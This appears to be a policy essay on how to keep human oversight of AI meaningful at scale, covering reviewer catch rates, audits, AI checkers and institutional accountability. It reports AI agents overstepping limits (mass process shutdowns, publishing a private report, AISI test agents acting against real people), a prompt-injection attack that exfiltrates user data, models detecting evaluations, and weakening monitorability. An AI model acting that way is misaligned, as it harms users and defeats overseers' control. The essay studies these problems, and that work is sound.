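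The headline figures also count only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. Anthropic had separately tested an earlier version for false alarms and found that it blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. But that version let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

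Evidence from real use supports the experiment's finding, but it is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which a person approved the actions, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

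Many users had already stopped reviewing everything. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off. People may stop reviewing requests when approval becomes tiresome enough. If they do, a study of those who still see the requests will overstate how much human review takes place.

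Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action. One explanation is that people pay more attention when they are asked about the direction of the work and asked less often. But the two rates don't measure how well people catch errors. Most single actions are harmless, so 3 per cent may be close to the right number to reject, and a user may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job another way. Nobody planted dangerous plans in the experiment to see how many the testers would notice.

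Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, which real customers depend on. This advice makes sense if users examine a few such changes carefully, instead of clicking through them among hundreds of others. Anthropic drew this distinction when it introduced auto mode, which it said was arguably a step backwards for anyone who really did examine each action. The experiment found that people missed six in seven dangerous commands, but it measured ordinary clicking, so it is no evidence of how well careful reviewers would do.

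### Effects that arrive before the reviewer

A reviewer with very few outputs to check can still act too late. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds, and the person watching it needs 30 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press stop. The agent will take 15 more actions in that time. She can reverse those actions if the agent is renaming files, but if it is deleting the only copies, she can't recover the files even once she knows what happened.

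Anthropic describes two incidents inside the company. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had lined up deletions that would have brought down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another session, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped both actions before they took effect. Someone who only read the logs the next morning would have been too late to save the training jobs or keep the report private.

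If people review an AI agent's actions only afterwards, the agent can act before anyone can intervene, even if it works slowly enough for a human to follow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, discusses one of its own incidents in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a small number of test runs, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took "sustained" action against real people. Nothing suggests that each step was too quick for a human to follow. AISI afterwards paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

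Making an agent wait for permission gives people time to check each action, but can leave them with too many to check. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions in an hour. If a person needs ten seconds to approve each one, approving an hour of the agent's work takes five hours. Waiting for approval also removes much of the benefit the organisation bought the agent for. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Those who switched may have been more productive to begin with, but a manager who sees that figure will want a good reason to keep requiring people to approve each action.

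Some outputs can wait for review without much harm. A benefits office can hold a refusal letter overnight, since the claimant would hardly notice an extra day. But a system that blocks fraudulent card payments has to decide while the customer is standing at the till, so no number of staff could review each decision in time.

### Outputs that are hard to judge

Even with enough time, a person may not be able to judge what she is reading. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a comment on Anthropic's announcement, gives an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The notes accompanying a piece of software tell the agent to download some model files with a certain program and then run the tests. Both steps look like ordinary work, but the download program is malicious and sends the user's data to the attacker.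 Willison accepts that auto mode's automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but doesn't see how any version of it could stop this attack. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, though Willison would like more independent confirmation.

A person approving the same download would be no better able to judge it, because nothing on her screen is wrong. She would have to read the program's code, which might take an hour. Harder reviews take longer, so they require more reviewers. If each of the agency's 100,000 daily drafts took an hour to judge, it would need 16,667 reviewers.

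An organisation might instead ask several people to make the same quick check. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6 per cent of errors, then *n* reviewers together catch 1 − 0.864*ⁿ* of them. Catching 90 per cent takes 16 reviewers per draft, or more than 13,000 people at the benefits agency. In practice it would take more, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If the payslip never appears on the screen, all 16 will miss the redundancy payment.

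Checking an AI system's work doesn't always get harder as the system becomes more capable, since some hard work is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct, however long it took to solve. In science, though, checking an idea can take far longer than producing it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. If an agent proposes 200 plausible hypotheses in a day and a laboratory can test five a month, testing them all would take more than three years. Reading the proposals faster would not help much, because a well-argued hypothesis can still be false.

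With AI agents, a reviewer may also have to work out why a system acted as it did. This depends on the system's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One important kind of evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before acting. A reviewer who reads that an agent deleted a file because the user asked it to can check whether the user made that request.

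This evidence is getting worse. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, AISI had results from its own tests of new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

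A downward trend doesn't mean that monitoring has stopped working, but it affects automated checks as well as human reviewers. Organisations now commonly use one AI system to read another's actions and reasoning, and those short of reviewers can hand over some of the reading this way. But if the record no longer reveals why an agent acted, it will mislead the software too.

### How much still passes through people

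Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development at Google, one of the companies with the most capable AI, but that people were still involved. It found no significant acceleration of the work from end to end.

A person can be involved in an AI's work without reviewing the result. An engineer who tells an agent what to build and sends back its first two attempts has steered the work, even if she never reads the final version closely.

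According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, and human developers reviewed it. If Google's engineers had kept writing the same amount by hand, the total amount of new code would have tripled, and so would the amount to review. They may well have written less by hand, in which case the increase was smaller.

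The situation may be changing. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview reported at the end of November in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That could be true even if people are doing as much work as before. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 code changes a month and 9,000 of them, or 90 per cent, need a person's help. If AI quadruples the number of changes while the share that needs help falls to 50 per cent, people will have to help with 20,000.

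## Ways to make limited human attention go further

An organisation that can't have people read every output can have them concentrate on risky cases or check random samples. It can also give them more useful work, such as setting limits in advance, using other AI systems as checkers, or judging whether the whole arrangement works. Each method leaves some outputs that nobody looks at, so somebody also has to be responsible for those.

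### Sending people the riskiest cases

The most common approach is to sort outputs by how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. Low-risk outputs take effect at once, and the rest need a person's approval. Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations that use AI agents to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has put off limits. An organisation can also stop requiring approval for a kind of action once an agent has proved reliable at it.

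Reviewing only some of the drafts can save a lot of work. Suppose the benefits agency with 100,000 drafts a day, 1,000 of them wrong, sends caseworkers 5,000 drafts that contain 600 of the errors. Caseworkers who catch half of the errors they see will stop 300. If they read everything and still caught half, they would stop 500, but the agency would need twenty times as many caseworkers. The work also becomes less monotonous, because 12 per cent of the drafts they read are wrong instead of 1 per cent. But caseworkers can't stop the other 400 errors, because they never see those drafts.

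People or software must therefore decide which cases count as risky. People can write a rule based on facts the agency already has, for example that a caseworker must read every refusal that could lead to an eviction. California's SB 1120 takes this approach by sending denials of care to a doctor and letting software approve treatment. Such rules are crude, but they send cases to a person even when the software has detected nothing wrong.

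The alternative is to let the AI system choose which cases people review, usually by referring those where its confidence is low. This can be more selective, but it fails when the system is confidently wrong. For example, a system that mistakes a redundancy payment for a salary may still have high confidence in its result and so not refer the case.

Two equally accurate systems can differ greatly in how well they identify their own mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records. In one type of case, an agent had to determine whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each case, the agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule determined which verdicts a clinician should review. For each agent, the researchers looked for the rule that required the least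 clinician review while making the agent and the clinicians together right 76 per cent of the time, then tested it on new cases.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. But to reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its cases and Sonnet 5 of only 29.6 per cent. At 100,000 decisions a day, the difference would be 9,600 reviews, which a buyer could not tell from the accuracy scores alone. The target was also modest, since a service that just meets it gets nearly a quarter of its cases wrong.

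When reviewers read only high-risk cases, whoever sets the risk threshold has to answer for the cases that go unread. At an agency, for example, only the manager who set the threshold can explain why a caseworker didn't need to read certain files. A manager who is short of staff will be tempted to shorten the queue by classifying more cases as low-risk, so the agency should record every change to the threshold and the reason for it.

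### Checking a random sample

Random audits can find mistakes that nobody thought to look for. If a share *p* of outputs are faulty and reviewers check *n* outputs at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one faulty output is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If 1 output in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The necessary sample size depends on how rare the fault is and hardly at all on the total number of outputs, so 3,000 is enough whether a service makes 100,000 decisions or 10 million.

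That assumes reviewers never miss a fault. If they catch only 13.6 per cent of faults, as the software testers did with dangerous commands, the probability of finding one drops to about a third. The agency would have to check about 22,000 files to get back to 95 per cent.

Slower checks may therefore take less time overall. Checking 22,000 files for three minutes each takes 1,100 hours. If a 15-minute check caught 90 per cent of faults, the agency would need to check only about 3,300 files, which would take about 830 hours. Few organisations could spend 15 minutes on every output, but many could do so for a sample.

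Imperfect reviewers also make a clean result less reassuring. When a sample of *n* contains no faults, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 3,000 files, that upper limit is 1 in 1,000, but if reviewers catch only 13.6 per cent of faults, it rises to about 1 in 136.

The agency may have to sample small groups more heavily. If 2 per cent of claimants do seasonal work, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of them. If the system gets a tenth of their claims wrong, reviewers can expect to see at most six errors, and may not notice what they have in common. Sampling 300 seasonal workers would raise that number to 30. Drawing the sample after the system has produced its outputs also helps, because neither the staff nor an AI agent can then treat the audited cases differently.

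Audits do little for any one claimant. If auditors check 3,000 of 100,000 decisions, 97 per cent of claimants get no check. Audits help when the auditor recognises a pattern and the agency reopens every similar case.

Somebody must have the authority to act on what monitoring tools detect, and organisations often neglect this step. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing AI in use. It found many designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic conditions, and the tools rarely connected what they detected to a person accountable for acting on it.

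### Setting limits in advance

People can also spend their time on the AI's instructions. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If the group head had to approve each one, she might as well do the work herself.

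Instead she writes what they call a normative agenda. It covers what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, and when it must stop and ask. It also includes the considerations that should guide the agent when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to her students. After the agent has worked for a while, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda, and the cycle repeats.

The inspection matters because an agent can go wrong even when each step looks right. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, either that the slot is taken or that the topic seems minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. She would probably have approved each refusal if asked about it separately. She can see that the agenda should have protected time for students only when she looks at the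 refusals together.

This saves more human effort than tiering, because the work of writing an agenda doesn't grow with the number of actions. But she has to accept that some harm will happen before she discovers what she left out of the agenda. The method also requires an agent that reliably follows the agenda and keeps records short and clear enough for a person to read. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using the agent for high-risk work if current technology can't meet these requirements.

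They divide responsibility according to what went wrong. If she wrote a careless agenda or never checked the results, she is answerable and may deserve blame. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the provider is answerable. If neither was at fault, she still has to explain what happened.

Baum and colleagues recognise that agendas and inspection records could give an appearance of control that nobody exercises. One sign of this would be an agenda that has stayed the same through a year of inspections. Their account also covers only one person supervising her own agents. Parliament, the minister, the manager and the software company would each write part of a benefits agency's agenda, and after a mistake each could blame somebody else's part.

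### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI can help people oversee other AI systems in several ways. In screening, an AI system reads every output and passes suspicious ones to a person. In critique, it lists possible problems with an output so the person knows what to check first. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. For example, one might argue that a £6,000 payment is a salary and the other that it is redundancy pay, each pointing to evidence in the file. The hope is that debate will let people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone, because a capable opponent will point out the flaws in a bad argument.

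Screening saves the most time because people never see most outputs. Critique and debate still need a person for each case, so they mainly help by making hard cases easier to judge.

An AI system that checks another system's work needs checking too, and so does any further AI system added to check it. People can end this chain by testing the checker themselves on cases where they already know the answer, and by reviewing a sample of the outputs it has passed. This takes far less work than reading every output, but they have to repeat it whenever the checker or the system it checks changes.

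A checker that does well overall can also miss a system's errors if it tends to make the same ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had AI models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

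Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more.

Later studies have found the same problem in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

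When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time when they all agreed. The panel as a whole scored 72.0 per cent, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, but some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. That explanation is less likely to apply to forecasts, because events show who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by three leading companies' models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language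 models and decision models tended to make the same errors, and that passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two checkers will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability that both accept is

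*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about 2.1 per cent do, which is about four times as many.

A common remedy is to pair models from different families, meaning different developers or model lines. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models, using readings of the models' internal activity, and found that it reduced the correlation between models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models. Choosing a more accurate checker generally mattered more than choosing an unrelated one. These models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues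 expect that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

They also describe a way to detect some errors that two models share, without knowing the right answers. A person can ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72, and separately whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. An agency could similarly ask whether a claimant has a regular income and whether she has none. But if both models always mistook redundancy pay for salary, their answers would be consistent and the test would miss the error.

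Shared errors limit debate too, because neither side will attack a mistake that both make. Goel and colleagues consider debate more promising than having one model mark another's work, but they didn't test it.

Human reviewers may therefore be most useful checking the outputs that all the AI systems accepted. Software can easily flag disagreements between systems, but agreement can hide a shared mistake. People also share mistakes, though to a lesser degree. On the same task, Kohli's measure gave 5.8 votes for people and 2.2 for the models. Human reviewers still miss some of the same things as the software, and Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the company's automated check had missed. An auditor who starts from the original documents, without seeing the systems' conclusions, has a better chance of noticing something new.

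These measures do not make the AI checker accountable. If an agency explains a wrongful refusal by saying that a second AI system approved it, a court or ombudsman should ask why the agency trusted that system and what tests the agency had run.

### Making the institution prove its case

An agency might adopt all of these methods and run them badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

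Green first criticizes these policies for assuming that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, although most of the research suggests they can't. Green acknowledges exceptions, such as the staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. But a policymaker can't assume that any particular office will do as well.

The second criticism is that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match, in a case that became public in 2020. The companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

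Green proposes two-stage institutional oversight, which begins with an agency showing in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm becomes. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself. If the decision requires much discretion and the algorithm is poor, people alone should decide. In cases between these two, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

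If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency must also provide evidence that the oversight works. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who would do the job, and then monitoring once the system is in use. In the proposal's second stage, the agency publishes its case for the algorithm and can't use it until the public or an elected body approves. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council publishes the departments' reports and discusses them at an open meeting.

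This puts responsibility on the people who chose the system, and requires a few large decisions instead of thousands of small ones. But institutions may not be able to make those decisions well. Green calls robust public participation an open challenge and offers no evidence that councils or agencies have the necessary staff and expertise. Councillors who approve a 300-page technical report after ten minutes' discussion are making the same mistake as the hurried caseworker, with far greater consequences. Software also changes quickly, so evidence about one version may be of little use in judging the next.

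Some of the evidence is easier to collect than it sounds. An agency with 100 reviewers can estimate their overall catch rate to within about 5 percentage points by planting 400 errors among their normal files, or four per reviewer. A council can see that a reported catch rate of 14 per cent is too low without understanding how the software works. But it must be willing to refuse, and it needs someone independent to confirm that the planted errors were realistic. Small towns may have to share such experts or rely on a national body.

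### One service, 100,000 decisions a day

At the benefits agency, checking every draft for three minutes would take 834 reviewers. A combined arrangement might look like this, if each person spends six hours a day on cases:

| Work that people do | Cases a day | Minutes each | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide high-stakes cases | 3,000 | 10 | 84 |
| Examine drafts that an AI checker flags | 2,000 | 6 | 34 |
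| Audit a random sample of the rest | 600 | 15 | 25 |
| Hear appeals | 200 | 60 | 34 |
| Total | 5,800 | | 177 |

Managers write limits beforehand that send a caseworker every case that could lead to an eviction or has conflicting income records. The AI checker reads the other 97,000 drafts and flags 2,000. Auditors then sample the 95,000 that both AI systems accepted, because any errors the two systems share would be there.

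Suppose 300 of the day's 1,000 wrong drafts are among the high-stakes cases, the checker flags another 400, and people catch 60 per cent of the errors in each group. They would stop 420 errors, compared with 500 under full review if reviewers caught half. These figures are invented, and the agency would have to measure its own, but they illustrate how about a fifth of the staff might do nearly as well as a good version of full review.

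In this example, 580 wrong decisions still go out each day, including 300 that nobody has seen. If the auditors catch 90 per cent of the errors in their sample, they will find about eight of these unseen errors in a five-day week. If four of the eight involve redundancy pay, a manager can have staff search for every recent claim with a one-off payment, correct the mistakes and pay the arrears. She can then change the limits so that such claims go to a caseworker.

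Once a year, the head of the agency would publish the audit results and the catch rates for planted errors, and ask an elected body to renew permission for the arrangement. If the agency refused a claim and nobody had read the refusal, the claimant could have a person hear her appeal. She could also ask why nobody had read it, and the head of the agency would have to answer.

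## Which decisions about AI should stay with people

The head of the benefits agency can leave most drafts unread because she and her managers have already decided which cases a caseworker must read, what counts as a bad audit result and how many wrong decisions a day the agency will tolerate. AI could help with those choices too. An agency that trusts one AI system to check 97,000 drafts a day might ask another to set the checker's threshold, and later to decide whether next month's version of the software is good enough to use.

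Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that lets a management platform set its own intermediate goals. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrol the areas with the most recorded incidents, and the extra patrols record more incidents there. Someone who reviewed any one of these decisions would probably approve it, because the platform works as its designers intended. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as bad data, from political ones, where officials never decide how to weigh fairness against efficiency. AI may become very good at finding bad data, but that would not justify letting it decide how much fairness a city should give up for efficiency.

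### How AI takes over part of the decision

Before the agency can use a new version of its software, somebody has to write the rules it must follow, test it, work out what the results mean and accept the remaining risk. Somebody also has to release it and stop it if it goes wrong. AI can already draft rules, invent test cases, run them and summarise the results. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, thinks everyone working in AI governance probably relies on chatbots, at least for research and editing.

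The volume of material makes it tempting to delegate more. Suppose the test results for a new version fill 5,000 pages. At 40 pages an hour, the head of the agency would need 125 hours to read them, so she reads a ten-page summary written by an AI system. The summary gives an overall error rate of 3 per cent, about the same as before, but omits that the rate for seasonal workers has doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Seasonal workers make up only 2 per cent of claimants, so this adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. She signs the approval, but the AI system made much of the decision by leaving out the figure for seasonal workers.

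Nobody at the agency chose to delegate that decision. She could have guarded against it by specifying in advance what the summary had to include, such as an error rate for every sizeable group, and by having someone check part of it against the original results. She also needs the power to act on what she learns. The lawyer Arthur Sidney argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that someone must be able to suspend a system, require more review and accept responsibility for failures.

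### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long had to supervise bodies that know more than they do. The US Congress, for example, creates expert agencies to regulate areas such as medicines and air pollution. Courts review the agencies' decisions, although judges usually know less about the subject than the officials do. An agency can also drift from its purpose, for instance by growing too close to the industry it regulates. Caputo argues that AI systems used in governance would likewise know more than their overseers and might have different aims. Administrative law, which controls agencies, may therefore show when to delegate decisions to AI systems.

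A 1928 Supreme Court ruling requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. On questions of major importance, courts also expect Congress to be explicit about what it is delegating. These rules suggest that people should give AI systems narrow, stated purposes. The head of the benefits agency might tell an AI system to design each month's audit to detect any group of claimants with an error rate above 5 per cent. Simply telling it to look after quality would be too broad. Caputo adds that people might have to design some rules themselves, such as those on critical risk thresholds and the use of autonomous AI in the military, or closely instruct and supervise any AI system that helps.

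Courts make up for what they don't know by examining how an agency reached its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the US road safety regulator's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator doubted that drivers would keep the automatic belts attached, but it hadn't considered requiring airbags instead. The judges could see that omission without knowing how many lives airbags would save. An agency must also give its real reasons for a decision, rather than respectable ones it thought of later.

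Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons and follow set procedures too. By studying a model's internal workings or reading the reasoning it writes out before acting, people might even learn more about its real reasons than they can about an official's. That now looks less certain, because the UK's AI Security Institute has found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A well-written but misleading explanation may leave a court worse off than no explanation.

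Public participation helps make rules better and more legitimate. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. In the benefits example, a fruit grower might point out that pickers often receive a whole season's bonus in one payment, which the staff and the software could both have overlooked. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider such comments and address them rationally.

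Caputo's last lesson is that it can be sensible to rely on someone else's expertise. Congress, for example, couldn't do the agencies' work itself and remain a representative legislature. But people still disagree about how much freedom agencies should have. From 1984, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 because it gave agencies too much autonomy.

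These lessons suggest that delegation is reasonable when the task has a clear and limited purpose, people can check the procedure, and those affected have a say. They also suggest that people should keep more of a decision the more it matters for human life. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and the lessons don't amount to a formula.

Caputo applies this to three decisions that AI companies face. The first is when to carry out a comprehensive evaluation of a system's risks. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. The second is how to divide limited "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. AI might do this better than people, provided it explained its choices and a person approved any very large shift. The third is how much computing power each user gets. Software already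 allocates it in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and if access becomes essential to modern life, users may need enforceable rights like those of benefit claimants.

Caputo seems to treat thresholds both as something to reserve for people and as something AI could propose. The difference probably lies in what crossing the threshold does. If a threshold for further testing is slightly too low, the company wastes some money. But a threshold for how much risk to impose on the public determines who may be harmed, and more research can't show where to set it.

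### Where the analogy breaks

A parliament can question the people who run an agency, and a government can dismiss them. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses central banks to show how heavily oversight relies on these powers. Legislators can look at the inflation figures, call the bank's governor to testify, judge the governor's explanation with help from staff economists, and eventually appoint somebody else. An AI system could produce testimony, but legislators might not be able to evaluate it, and Rost sees no equivalent of replacing the personnel.

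An agency can switch to another company's software, often faster than a government can remove an official. But dismissing an official also warns her successor, whereas a new model may have much the same faults as the old one, since models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. If the agency has let its experienced staff go, it may also be unable to do its work while it looks for a replacement.

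AI systems are easier to question than civil servants in one respect, because an investigator can give a system the same case a hundred times, changing one fact each time, and see what alters the result. A civil servant would remember the earlier questions. But she can say that her manager told her to ignore the seasonal workers, and an investigation of the software might never discover such an instruction.

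### The case for delegating more

People in power are sometimes dishonest, and the people who supervise them may be too. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* proposes AI systems that monitor politicians and executives, help them reason and flag misconduct. It raises the question of how anyone could ensure, with 99.99 per cent reliability, that a team of 20 people never takes bribes or intentionally deceives. This is hard because, if each person independently has a 99 per cent chance of staying honest for a year, the chance that all 20 do is only about 82 per cent. For the team to reach 99.99 per cent, each member would have to reach 99.9995 per cent.

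The essay also proposes a way to oversee the overseers. Few leaders would let another person read all their messages, but they might accept an AI system that read everything and revealed only serious misconduct. Human evaluators would test the system without seeing the private material. Governments could then demand higher standards of honesty from AI companies before letting them develop more dangerous technology.

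Proving such reliability would be difficult. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. The attempts would also have to resemble real bribes and threats closely enough that the system didn't treat them as tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Copies of a model also share weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, whereas a criminal who wants to corrupt 20 officials has to approach each one.

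*A Case for Superhuman Governance* favours using AI to help top executives rather than replace them any time soon. It suggests requiring both a person and an AI system to authorise sensitive actions, which would make corruption harder because bribing the official or manipulating the system would not be enough on its own. This safeguard works only if the official exercises her own judgement, and the essay concedes that people may become complacent.

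Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, takes the argument further by asking what role company directors will have. In one example, a firm sells tax preparation software that updates itself whenever the tax code changes. At first, the board has to decide whether human tax specialists should check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan thinks the directors could fulfill their duty just by making sure it stays better, much as accountants aren't expected to check a calculator by hand. If machines also become better at monitoring, the need for directors' oversight will shrink further.

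American law currently prevents AI from serving as a company director. Delaware, for example, requires every director to be a natural person. Fagan's argument is convincing for tasks where the firm can find out who was right, such as applying a tax rule. But more accurate calculations don't help a board decide how aggressively to interpret unclear rules, or whether to sell a product that saves most customers money but exposes a few to heavy penalties.

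### The case against: who could check the overseer?

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To see what depends on that assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any person or institution across many fields of government. The system has a limited role, such as verifying compliance with treaties, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems don't require it to be hostile.

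The system then has to meet six requirements, which Rost first tests on human institutions. Two of them, legitimacy and accountability, are familiar. Corrigibility means that people can correct the system or shut it down, and non-domination means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. Subsidiarity means leaving a task to the lowest level of government that can do it effectively. Resilience means that one failure doesn't cause everything else to fail.

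| Requirement | Human comparison | Problem with a far more capable AI system | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Judges using risk scores | Citizens can't follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Disclosure, explanation and sanctions weaken together | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Emergency powers | Nobody has shown how to guarantee control | Technical progress |
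| Non-domination | The European Commission | People can't effectively contest its power | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments in the EU | Its success attracts more tasks | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

According to Rost, the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience are structural, so they would remain however engineers built the system. Better technology might improve accountability and corrigibility. Normally, though, one part of accountability can make up for weakness in another. A central bank, for example, can be secretive and still have to explain itself to a committee of legislators. With an AI system, the parts would weaken together. If the legislators can't judge the system's performance, neither more published documents nor its explanations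 will help them, and they won't know when to impose a penalty.

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasons that people cannot see from reasons they could not understand. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime, is a fairly simple statistical model whose developer keeps its method secret. Disclosing the method would largely fix that, but disclosure wouldn't help if nobody could understand the reasoning. Knowing more also doesn't give someone the right to rule. A doctor may know much better than her patient what he should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

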